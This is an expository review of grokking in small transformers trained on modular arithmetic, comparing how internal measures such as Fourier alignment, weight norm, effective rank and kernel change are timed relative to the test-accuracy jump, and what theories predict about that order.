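# When internal measures change relative to the test-accuracy jump in grokking

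## Grokking, the internal measures, and how a lead is timed

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training examples early but starts to do well on unseen examples only much later, often abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to fill in blanks in arithmetic tables. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, accuracy on the training half of the table came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

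*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) calls the stretch between fitting the training data and the test-accuracy jump the plateau phase. The training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is near zero, and neither accuracy curve moves. The weights keep changing, though, and researchers have proposed many internal quantities that change during the plateau, during the jump or after it. If one of them reliably changed before the jump, it would be a clue to what causes the jump and perhaps a warning of it. But whether a quantity counts as changing first depends on several choices about how the changes are timed.

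### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The standard experiment is addition modulo a prime number p, where the count starts again from 0 after p − 1. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of them, about 3,830 sums, and tested on the rest. Their one-layer transformer reads "a b =" and scores each of the 113 possible answers, so blind guessing gets under 1% right. Each number enters as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 50 comes after 49.

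They trained with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. That proportion is the learning rate (0.001) times the decay strength λ (1), or 0.1%, so a weight that no longer helped to fit the data would shrink to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (one pass through the data).

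Training accuracy quickly reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbs to nearly 100%. The same happens with five different random seeds, which set a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.

Even on the same task, the length of the wait varies with the amount of training data and with regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay). Nanda and colleagues found that less weight decay meant a much longer wait, that their networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, and that with enough data the gap between the training and test curves closed. The million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so the requirement is not universal. Power and colleagues also found that, on a table of permutations of five objects with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing another 1% of the data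 added 40–50% to the median time to generalise.

Modular addition suits the study of timing because researchers know what the general rule looks like. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered their trained network and found that it places the inputs a and b at angles on a circle, adds the angles with trigonometric identities, and scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). It does this at five frequencies k, where k is the number of times the numbers wind round the circle, and all five cosines peak together only when c is the right answer. The rule works equally well for sums outside the training set.

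### Five families of measure

Fourier alignment is the most direct check for such a rule. It splits the embedding (the table of vectors that stand for the input numbers) into frequencies and measures how much of the strength is concentrated in a few of them. A network that uses the circle rule has a few strong frequencies, whereas one that has memorised its sums should spread its strength across many. Nanda and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, while *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses the share of the variation in hidden activations that depends only on a + b. Some Fourier measures can be computed only after training. The "restricted loss", for instance, is the loss that remains after deleting every frequency except the five that the finished network uses.

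Weight norm is the overall size of the weights. A lookup table for thousands of sums needs larger weights than the circle rule does, so under weight decay the norm should fall as the network replaces the table with the rule. Grokking does not require that fall, though. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked although the regularisation pushed their weights upwards. Definitions differ here too. The usual norm is the square root of the summed squares, but Nanda and colleagues plot the sum of squares itself, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) plots a root mean square. The root mean square only rescales the usual norm, but the sum of squares falls proportionally faster. When it has dropped to 75% of its old value, the norm is still at 87%, so a "75%" rule would pick out a different step for each.

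Effective rank measures how many directions carry most of the variation in a weight or activation matrix. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the matrix that turns the last hidden layer into answer scores has a rank of about 10, out of a possible 113, because the network uses five frequencies and each needs two directions, a sine and a cosine. Effective rank should therefore drop when a network changes from memorising to using the rule. Some studies compute it from the entropy of the singular values (the strengths of the directions). Others use a participation ratio, which equals k when k directions are equally strong and the rest are zero.

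Kernel change is change in the neural tangent kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. Two inputs are similar if a small weight change that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. In lazy training, a network stays close to its starting weights, so its kernel hardly changes and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for the distance between the kernels K₁ and K₂ at two moments, 1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖‖K₂‖), which is zero if they differ only in scale. If a network memorised lazily and then built new features for the rule, this distance would stay near zero at first and then rise. The kernel can also change without becoming better suited to the task, so some studies also track its alignment with the correct answers.

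The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes as a formal version of Occam's razor. The LLC measures how quickly the volume of weight settings around a trained network shrinks as the limit on their loss is lowered towards the trained network's own loss. It should fall when a network replaces a memorised table with a compact rule, because the rule leaves more weights free to vary and the volume shrinks more slowly. Computing the LLC exactly is infeasible for a real network, so *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimates it by sampling nearby weights with noisy gradient steps.

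### Turning curves into a lead

The memorisation step is the first training step at which training accuracy reaches a set level, usually 99% or 100%. The grokking step is the first at which test accuracy reaches its own level. Give the internal measure a threshold too, and

lead = grokking step − step at which the measure crosses its threshold

lead fraction = lead ÷ grokking step

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) tracks the distance between the centres of the answer classes in the network's last hidden layer, divided by the scatter within each class. In one run on multiplication modulo 97, test accuracy passed 95% at step 5,300. The ratio reached 2.5 times its baseline at step 4,800, a lead of 500 steps, or 9%. The weight norm dropped below 75% of its baseline at step 5,500, a lag (negative lead) of 200 steps.

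All of these numbers depend on rules that the experimenter chooses, and the rules differ between studies. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, also puts the grokking step at 95% test accuracy. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses 98%, held for three evaluations in a row, and Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, use the first step at 99%. The rules for timing changes in the internal measures vary even more.

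| Study | Grokking step | When the measure counts as having moved |
|---|---|---|
| Golwala | first check above 95% | 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 (weight norm: below 75% of it) |
| Sivasankar | first check at 95% | a fixed level of 0.50, reached once or held for 500 steps |
| *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | 98% for three checks | at least 10 times the median of its first three readings |
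| Wang and colleagues | first step at 99% | 10 times the run's own baseline for two windows in a row |

The choice of threshold has fairly little effect on the measured time of memorisation. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) timed memorisation both by 99% training accuracy and by a cut-off on the training loss, and the two times were within 20 steps of each other. The choice matters far more at the end of the plateau.

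### How much the rules matter

The lead measured in a single training run depends on the threshold used to flag a change. Suppose a measure grows exponentially from its baseline m₀, so that m(t) = m₀·exp(t/τ), where τ is the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. It reaches k times its baseline at t = τ·ln k, so raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5 times baseline delays the flag by τ·ln 2, or 693 steps if τ = 1,000 steps. If the grokking step comes at t = 2,500, the lead shrinks from 1,584 steps to 891. With a threshold of ten times baseline, the lead is 197 steps, and with twenty times, the flag comes 496 steps after the grokking step.

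Changing the threshold can even reverse the order in which two measures cross it. Suppose A grows as above from step 0, while B stays constant until step 1,000 and then grows five times as fast. With a threshold of 2.5 times baseline, A crosses first, at step 916, and B crosses at step 1,183. With a threshold of 5 times baseline, B crosses first, at step 1,322, and A crosses at step 1,609. The order reverses because raising the threshold delays a slow, early measure more than a fast, late one.

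Real networks show effects of this size. Sivasankar trained 20 transformers on modular multiplication at each of three primes and tracked how far the hidden units agreed on a single frequency. At p = 59, the mean lead was 2,850 steps when one crossing of the threshold was enough and 1,960 when the measure had to stay above it for 500 steps. At p = 113, the same change reduced the lead from 890 to 405. Wang and colleagues found a median lead of 1,774 steps for an alarm at 5 times baseline and 1,068 for their stricter rule in the table. These medians are harder to compare because the stricter rule missed one of the five runs that grokked, and the looser rule also raised an alarm in 11 of the 12 runs that never grokked.

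The baseline causes trouble of its own. Sivasankar compared several ways of reading the same activations and noticed that untrained networks already scored up to about 0.24 on one reading and 0.05 on another. A shared threshold of 0.50 then demands a much bigger rise from the second. (After correcting for this, the favoured reading still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime, so the order survived, though part of the gap did not.)

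A baseline taken late in training can hide a lead. Golwala takes it at step 3,000, checks every 100 steps, and reports that the lead vanishes when half of the table is in the training set because the internal change and the jump then happen almost together. That may be true, but that run grokked at step 3,100, the first step at which a change could have been flagged, so it could not have shown a lead. With 40% of the table, the run grokked at step 3,000, so the baseline came from a network that had already generalised.

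Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely a lead can be timed. If the internal change and the accuracy jump are both dated on a 100-step grid, a reported lead of 500 steps can be anything between 400 and 600. The grid can also miss short events. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) studies networks whose accuracy breaks down some time after grokking, and compares a 100-step log with a much denser one. In one seed, the coarse log put the first breakdown at step 17,500, only six steps late, but in another it missed the brief early breakdowns. The same paper dates grokking by the start of a streak of good evaluations in one set of runs and by the end of a six-check streak in another. On a 100-step grid, the start and end of a six-check streak are 500 steps apart, as much as the whole lead in the example above.

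### What counts as the jump

Test accuracy often rises less abruptly in grokking than is commonly thought. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes a modular-addition run in which test accuracy passed 50% near step 7,000 and 90% near step 10,500, and ended between 96% and 99%. Timing grokking at 90% instead of 50% adds about 3,500 steps to the lead of every internal measure, and a 99% threshold might never have been reached.

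Test loss can also improve well before test accuracy does. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score, whereas the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. For example, a network that has memorised its training sums might be confidently wrong on a new one and give the right answer a probability of one in a million, so its loss on that sum is 13.8. If the right answer gets 1% thousands of steps later and a wrong one still gets 2%, the loss has dropped to 4.6 but accuracy on that sum is still zero. In the division run of Power and colleagues, validation loss peaked at about 100,000 steps, while validation accuracy came close to perfect only near a million. A measure that moved at step 200,000 would change hundreds of thousands of steps before accuracy reached the threshold, but about 100,000 steps after the loss began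 to fall.

Some studies date the change in an internal measure by the shape of its curve rather than by a threshold. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) uses the point where the smoothed effective rank falls fastest, and finds that it comes after the grokking step. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, uses the point after grokking where the rank settles near its final floor, and reports lags of 10,000 steps or more. This method can only find a lag, because the search starts at the grokking step. In one of the paper's transformers, 87% of the total fall in rank had happened by the grokking step. A rank measure can therefore be early or late in the same run, depending on whether one times most of the fall or its end.

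The grokking step varies with the random seed, so a lead measured on a single seed is only anecdotal evidence. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) trained five copies of one transformer that differed only in their seed, and the grokking step ranged from 9,200 to 26,500. A lead of 1,000 steps is 11% of the first figure and 4% of the second, which is why lead fractions are given beside raw leads. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), ten seeds of a far smaller network grokked between epochs 320 and 760.

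Runs that never grok within the training budget have no grokking step and therefore no lead, so they drop out of the average unnoticed, which can distort comparisons. In one set-up in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), 8 of 10 runs grokked, after 28,550 epochs on average; counting the two failures at the 50,000-epoch limit raises the average to 32,840. Any mean lead that includes only the runs that grokked has the same bias towards quick runs, and the bias grows as weight decay gets weaker and more runs fail.

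### Which measures lead, and is there one order?

Sivasankar points out that in all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised the training set before grokking, on average by a wider margin than the frequency measure's lead, so anything that changes while a network is fitting its data will "lead". Asking which measures lead is therefore useful only if the measure must also register the general rule taking shape, and not just the end of memorisation.

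Whether grokking counts as one transition depends on how stable the order of these changes is. If it is one transition, then Fourier alignment, norm, rank, kernel and LLC all measure the same event, and their order and relative spacing should survive a change of seed, task or weight decay, as long as the timing rules stay the same. Some evidence fits this view. In the five seeds of *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, the entropy of the network's singular values fell as Fourier alignment rose, with an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. But the spacing seems to differ between tasks. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the restricted loss starts to fall well before the test loss, during a phase that lasts some 8,000 epochs. On a task with a parity rule (an odd-or-even check), *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in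 Grokking* (2026) found a lead of about 50 epochs, which measurements taken every 100 steps could have missed. If spacings vary this much for reasons other than the timing rules, the more natural reading is that several processes run in parallel at different speeds, and that test accuracy jumps when the last one it needs has gone far enough.

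## What theory predicts about the order of events

In most theories of grokking, the network first quickly finds some way to fit its training set. The theories differ on what happens during the plateau before test accuracy jumps. In some, the weights slowly shrink, and in others the network slowly builds new features. A theory that specifies how long such a step takes also implies which internal measures should change early and which should change late.

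### A fast fit and a slow drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With weight decay, the weights w obey

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where F is the training loss. The first term improves the fit and the second pulls every weight towards zero. When λ is small, the first term is far stronger at the start, so the weights move almost as they would without weight decay and settle on a solution that fits the data. A large network has a continuous set of such solutions, and on that set the first term is zero, which leaves weight decay in charge. If its pull starts to spoil the fit, the first term grows again and cancels that part of the pull. The rest moves the weights slowly along the set of perfect fits, towards solutions with a smaller norm.

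Boursier and colleagues prove that this drift happens at times of order 1/λ. When the weights are plotted against λt instead of t, their paths approach a single curve as λ approaches zero. With ten times less weight decay, the network therefore passes through nearly the same sequence of solutions ten times more slowly. Measures that change during the drift should still change in the same order, with about ten times as much time between the changes.

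In one of their experiments, norm and rank fall together. They trained a model on half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with λ = 0.001. The training loss fell to zero by about time 1. Around time 100, all but three of the singular values began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the fitted matrix matched the true one. Since 1/λ is 1,000 here, the drift described as "of order 1/λ" began at about a tenth of 1/λ and ended at about ten times 1/λ.

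The theorem concerns only the weights and the training loss. It does not show that the test loss falls, although smaller norms often go with better generalisation. The proof also assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes the usual classification set-up, because once a network gets every training example right, scaling up its weights can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. The theorem therefore does not cover the addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which was trained on cross-entropy with AdamW.

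### How long the norm takes to fall

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the delay in training steps:

T_grok − T_mem is of order (1/ηλ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here T_mem and T_grok are the memorisation and grokking steps, η is the learning rate, ‖θ_mem‖ is the weight norm at memorisation, and ‖θ_post‖ is the norm of the solution that generalises.

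The formula comes from exponential shrinkage. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the training loss is close to zero, so weight decay does most of the work. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, and after T steps the norm is (1 − ηλ)^T · ‖θ_mem‖, or about e^(−ηλT) · ‖θ_mem‖. It reaches ‖θ_post‖ when

T = (1/ηλ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖ / ‖θ_post‖) = (1/2ηλ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

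This is half the expression in the law, but the two are consistent because "of order" leaves constant factors unspecified. The norms enter through a logarithm, so doubling the norm of the memorised solution adds only 0.69/(ηλ) steps.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The optimiser must first reach a high-norm fit. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, AdamW did so and grokked in all five runs, but plain stochastic gradient descent shrank the weights to almost nothing before it had memorised anything.
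- The learning rate must be at most λ/L, where L limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change.
- The test loss must stay high until the norm has come down to ‖θ_post‖. This puts the link between norm and generalisation into the theory by hand.
- The network's output must be close to linear in its weights. The paper's own bound calls for a width far above 2,000, and the transformer in the experiments has a width of 128. Truong and colleagues reply that the norm followed an exponential curve very closely anyway.

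The last assumption, that the model is linear in its weights, fixes its features, so we cannot use the law to predict when new features form.

The law predicts that the norm falls before the jump. If the squared norm has to fall sixfold, for example, the norm falls to 75% of its starting value about a third of the way through the delay. In Golwala's run, the norm fell to 75% of its baseline only after the jump. This is only weak evidence against the law, because the baseline was measured late and much of the shrinkage may have happened before then.

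In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the law overestimated the delay by about 25%. It gave 1,251 steps, against a measured average of 1,000, using a shrinkage rate that Truong and colleagues had fitted to the same runs. That rate was about 1.41ηλ for the squared norm, and they attribute the excess over ηλ to AdamW speeding up the contraction. But if every weight shrinks at rate ηλ, the squared norm shrinks at 2ηλ, so the measured contraction was slower than weight decay alone would produce. The analysis by Boursier and colleagues suggests a likely reason, which is that the gradient of the training loss counteracts any shrinkage that would worsen the fit.

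Changing the size of the addition table shows a similar mismatch. When Truong and colleagues raised the modulus from 53 to 127, the two norms moved closer together and the delay shortened, as the law predicts. Across 49 runs, predicted and measured delays correlated at 0.91. But the average predicted delay fell by 40%, from 1,679 steps to 1,004, while the measured one fell by 72%, from 2,086 to 585. The larger table also supplied nearly six times as many training sums, and the extra data may have sped up some process other than the change in the norm.

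### Weight changes that leave the training fit alone

In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim exactly solves the simpler case of a model that is linear in its weights and trained on squared loss with momentum. For example, suppose the model has two weights, and its predictions on the training examples depend only on the first, while its predictions on unseen examples depend on both. Training quickly fixes the first weight. The second doesn't affect the training loss, so only weight decay acts on it, and the test error falls as slowly as that weight shrinks. Kim proves more generally that the slow part of the test loss comes entirely from weight changes that alter predictions on unseen inputs but not on the training examples.

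Momentum changes the speed. It adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, so a single push ends up contributing 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times its own size. If weight decay enters as a penalty in the loss, momentum amplifies it too, and the slow component needs about

((1 − β)/ηλ) · ln(starting size / target size)

steps to shrink to its target. With β = 0.9, that is ten times faster than without momentum. If weight decay acts on the weights directly, momentum does not amplify it and the timescale returns to 1/ηλ. In a synthetic model with β = 0.95, the slow component shrank by about 0.21% per step with the penalty and 0.01% with direct decay, close to the predicted factor of 20. Two studies with the same η and λ can therefore have very different delays. (AdamW also applies its decay directly, but Kim's theory does not cover adaptive optimisers.)

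Kim then trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the number of steps needed to reach it was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/ηλ, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes. All 27 runs used the same starting weights and training set, so the experiment cannot show how the result varies between seeds.

One of Kim's runs shows where the linear picture fails. At step 2,000, before the network grokked, Kim identified the weight changes that would affect held-out sums but not training sums, then tracked that component of the weights. The component shrank several times more slowly than the test loss approached its final value, so the relevant directions must have been changing as the network learned new features. Kim therefore offers the theory as an account of the late relaxation, not of how features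 form or why accuracy jumps.

### When new features form

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives a theory of how features emerge in two-layer networks. The features are the hidden layer's activations for each input, and the readout layer turns them into an answer. In this theory, training goes through three stages.

During lazy fitting, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values because the gradient that reaches them is mostly noise. The readout learns to fit the training set from these random features, which amounts to memorising it. A perfect fit would leave no error and so no gradient for the hidden layer. Weight decay of strength λ keeps the readout slightly short of a perfect fit. The leftover error, which is proportional to λ when λ is small, carries information about the right answers to the hidden layer.

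This starts independent feature learning, in which each hidden unit climbs its own "energy function", a measure of how strongly the unit's activation is related to the answers. Tian proves that, for addition modulo an odd number with a quadratic activation, every peak of this function is a single frequency, the building block of the circle rule. The proof also shows that when training uses only part of the addition table, on the order of M·log M sums are enough to preserve the peaks for a modulus M. With too little data, the units may climb towards memorised solutions.

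Several units can end up on the same frequency while other frequencies go unused. In the last stage, called interacting features, units with similar activations push each other apart, and the gradient shifts towards the frequencies that are still missing.

Tian does not discuss most of the measures compared here, but the stages suggest when each should move.

| Stage | What changes | What the measures should do |
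|---|---|---|
| Lazy fitting | readout weights | Training accuracy rises; Fourier alignment of the hidden weights stays flat |
| Independent features | hidden weights, each unit separately | Fourier alignment rises, the kernel changes and effective rank starts to fall |
| Interacting features | the mix of frequencies across units | More frequencies come into use, so effective rank may rise again |

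The jump in test accuracy has no fixed place in this table. The network of Nanda and colleagues works with only five frequencies, so accuracy could jump before the missing ones appear. Tian also does not derive how long each stage lasts. In experiments on addition modulo 71, averaged over 15 seeds, the readout weights changed in a burst and the hidden weights followed, which supports the first part of the order. The same network did not grok without weight decay.

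In the lazy-to-rich account of grokking, feature learning likewise follows a lazy fit. Tian also predicts that features should form about ten times more slowly with ten times less weight decay, because the signal that drives feature learning is proportional to the weight decay λ.

### A delay without weight decay

A slow step can also have sources other than weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a small classifier whose inputs contain one weak but perfectly reliable feature, of strength ε, and hundreds of pure noise features. The noise weights settle in a time of order 1 and already fit much of the training set, because some noise happens to correlate with the labels in a small sample. The coefficient on the reliable feature is a product of two weights that start small, and it takes a time of order 1/ε to grow. A third timescale,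 1/λ, matters only if those two weights start out unequal.

Even here, learning the feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events. Test accuracy depends on the ratio of the reliable coefficient to the norm of the noise weights, and 95% accuracy requires a ratio of about 1.64. With 360 noise features and 400 training examples, the coefficient has to reach about 0.83 of its ideal value. A detector that fired at half of the ideal value would fire before the jump, and without weight decay the time between them would depend on ε and the data but not on λ. With almost as many noise features as examples, the noise weights are larger and shrink more slowly, so the model reaches high accuracy even later. Strong weight decay can prevent the jump. At ε = 0.01, a model with λ = 0.001 never reached 95%.

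### A jump between equilibrium states

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare grokking to vapour condensing into water. Physicists describe such a change with an order parameter, a single quantity that summarises the state of the system, such as its density. For a neural network, Rubin and colleagues use the alignment of a hidden unit's weights with a feature of the true rule. The most likely value of the order parameter is the one with the lowest negative log probability.

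In a first-order transition, the function being minimised has two separate valleys. As conditions change, the second valley becomes as deep as the first, and the favoured state jumps to it without passing through the values in between. In a continuous transition, a single valley gradually shifts or splits.

Each hidden unit that learns the feature reduces the remaining error and so leaves less pressure on the others to learn it, much as each droplet that condenses from a vapour lowers the pressure that produced it. Over a range of conditions, therefore, some units have the feature and others do not. For addition modulo 401, Rubin and colleagues calculate that this mixed phase lasts while the noise variance in training falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and that the error drops by 30% over that range. A measure averaged over all units could therefore change smoothly even though each unit jumps.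 Rubin and colleagues suggest looking for outlying weights or activations as a sign that a network is close to grokking.

The noise level, like the amount of data and the width of the network, is a setting that differs between networks. Rubin and colleagues analyse each network at equilibrium, after training so long that the distribution of its weights has stopped changing. Their theory therefore predicts the state a network should end up in, but not how long it takes to get there. Predicting that time would also require the height of the barrier between the valleys and the speed at which the optimiser crosses it. In addition, the calculation replaces the training set with an average over all possible data. This removes the gap between training and test performance, so the theory contains no plateau whose length it could predict.

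Later work has blurred this distinction. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the same theory as one in which the valleys swap as "regularization strength or training time increases", but Rubin and colleagues do not vary training time. They do remark that networks often respond similarly to more time and more data. That is natural when every step brings new examples, but grokking experiments reuse a fixed training set. The free-energy arguments behind the LLC also describe equilibrium, so applying them to changes over training requires the same care.

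A phase-transition theory can predict grokking times if it models training itself. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) does this for two simple rule-learning models and derives exact formulas for the distribution of those times.

### Telling one transition from several processes

These theories make the test for a single transition more precise, though it is a guide to interpreting evidence and not a theorem. If grokking is one transition, changing λ should speed up or slow down the whole sequence without changing the order or the lead fractions. If several processes drive the measures and respond differently to λ, the lead fractions should change, and some measures may swap places.

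Suppose that features form at step 2,000 regardless of the weight decay λ. The weight norm then shrinks at rate ηλ, with η = 0.001, and test accuracy jumps when the norm has halved. Halving takes ln 2/(ηλ) steps. With λ = 1, that is 693 steps, so test accuracy jumps at step 2,693, and the gap between feature formation and the jump is 26% of the steps up to the jump. With λ = 0.1, halving takes 6,931 steps, so the jump comes at step 8,931 and the gap is 78%. The table compares this with a case where features also form ten times more slowly when λ = 0.1, as Tian would predict.

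| Assumption | λ | Features form | Network groks | Lead | Lead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature time is fixed | 1 | 2,000 | 2,693 | 693 | 26% |
| Feature time is fixed | 0.1 | 2,000 | 8,931 | 6,931 | 78% |
| Feature time scales as 1/λ | 1 | 2,000 | 2,693 | 693 | 26% |
| Feature time scales as 1/λ | 0.1 | 20,000 | 26,931 | 6,931 | 26% |

The leads in steps are identical under the two assumptions, so we can only distinguish them by the lead fractions. But the fraction also stays constant under the second assumption, even though the network still goes through two processes. A changing lead fraction is therefore evidence against a single transition, while a constant one may only mean that both processes depend on λ in the same way.

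Some changes in the lead fraction are artefacts. Memorisation takes about the same number of steps at any small λ, so it takes up more of a short run than of a long one. Suppose a network memorises at step 500, a measure crosses its threshold 500/λ steps later, and accuracy jumps 1,000/λ steps after memorisation. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the lead fraction from 33% to 48%, although only the length of the plateau has changed. Dividing the lead by the time between memorisation and the accuracy jump gives 50% in both cases. In the fixed-feature example, with memorisation at step 500, the corrected fraction still rises from 32% to 82%.

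The norm at which shrinkage starts can also vary with λ. Truong and colleagues found that the squared norm at memorisation was about five times as large at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. The norm after grokking was also larger, so the logarithm in their formula changed only from 1.94 to 2.28, which is still enough to shift a lead fraction slightly. Small shifts are therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a threefold rise like the one in the example.

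The example's order, with features first and the norm later, is plausible for real transformers. Truong and colleagues tracked the share of Fourier energy outside the 21 frequencies that mattered most in their trained networks. That share would be about 78% for a random lookup table. In their transformers it was only 10–16% before the jump and less than 0.4% after it. Much of the Fourier structure was therefore in place before the jump. However, the networks grokked between steps 1,600 and 2,000, and measurements taken only every 500 steps are too sparse to show when that structure formed.

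When two processes respond to λ in the same way, an experimenter has to change one and leave the other alone to tell them apart. In Kim's linear model, multiplying the slow component of the weights and its momentum by some factor leaves every training prediction unchanged but shifts the time at which the component reaches its target. Kim measured a shift in the synthetic model that works out at 332 steps for each doubling, exactly as the theory predicts. It is still an open question whether a nonlinear network would respond in the same way.

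## Fourier measures across seeds

Nanda and colleagues knew which rule their addition network had learned, so they could look for it earlier in training. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The rule needs several because a single wave barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112 and a full turn is 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two waves together clearly separate it from the right answer.

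### What the key frequencies can do alone

The network's answer scores over the whole addition table can also be written as a sum of waves, and deleting some of those waves shows how well the rest predict the answers. Nanda and colleagues built two measures this way. One is the restricted loss, which keeps only the frequencies the finished network uses (the key frequencies). It falls once the circle rule works, even if something else in the network still overrides it.

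Conversely, the excluded loss is the network's loss on the training sums with only the key frequencies deleted. The deletion breaks the circle rule but should leave a memorised table working, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the rule for sums it had previously memorised.

A small example shows how the restricted loss can fall while the test loss stays high. Suppose that, on an unseen sum modulo 113, the circle rule puts the right answer 4 points above the rest, but leftovers of the memorised table add 9 points to one wrong answer. The right answer gets a probability of 0.7%, so the loss is 5.0, worse than the 4.7 of blind guessing. Without the leftovers, the probability is 33% and the loss is 1.1. If weight decay reduces the leftovers from 9 points to 5, the network still answers wrongly. At 3 points it answers correctly, although the rule has not changed.

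Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. During memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400), the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, and the restricted loss stays high. The later phases look like this:

| Measure | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | starts to fall | keeps falling |
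| Sum of squared weights | falls smoothly | falls sharply |
| Fourier sparsity (Gini coefficient) | rises slowly | rises sharply |

The two losses thus change during the plateau, while most of the rise in sparsity comes with the jump. All three are Fourier measures, so whether Fourier structure appears before the jump depends on which measure is used. They probably differ because remnants of the memorised table add strength at many frequencies. These remnants keep the Gini coefficient low until cleanup removes them, but they don't affect the restricted loss.

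Sparsity isn't necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, instead of weight decay. With half of the units off at each step, three networks finished with more than 99.95% test accuracy but an embedding Gini of only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for their networks with weight decay. A detector with a Gini threshold of 0.5 would have missed all three dropout networks.

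Both losses are computed using knowledge of the final network, but this is a limited concern. Nanda and colleagues also computed the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the largest value, which doesn't require that knowledge, and the curves looked broadly similar. They did not set thresholds for any of these measures. The 8,000 epochs of circuit formation are therefore the length of a phase, not the time between a measure's change and the jump in test accuracy. A threshold near the bottom of the restricted-loss curve would give a much shorter lead.

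### Does the order survive a change of seed?

Nanda and colleagues found the same sequence of phases in four more seeds. These networks used three or four key frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies were mostly different each time. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in different seeds. The timing of memorisation therefore cannot explain why some networks took longer to generalise than others.

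*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* has a larger sample of 20 small networks trained on addition modulo 31, each with its own starting weights and training set. At intervals during training, the experimenters fitted a new readout to the hidden layer, using only the training sums, and tested it on the held-out ones. They never put this readout into the network, but used it to test whether the features were already good enough for the general rule, regardless of how the network's own readout used them.

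The new readout reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500 in all 20 runs. The networks reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, so the readout was ahead by about 3,100 to 5,200 updates, or 33–44% of the grokking step. This is strong evidence on the order of events, because the experimenters fixed the settings and the time window before they drew the 20 runs. It also suggests that useful features alone do not determine when the jump happens. The experimenters fitted a new readout every 500 updates, so the features' timing can have varied by at most 500 updates between seeds, but the jump varied by about 2,000.

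The share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b rose over the same window, from about 0.02 to just under 0.12. According to the same paper, even an ideal network with squared activations would reach only 0.4, so this measure would never reach a fixed threshold of 0.5. The share is limited because squaring a sum of two waves also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b, which count against it.

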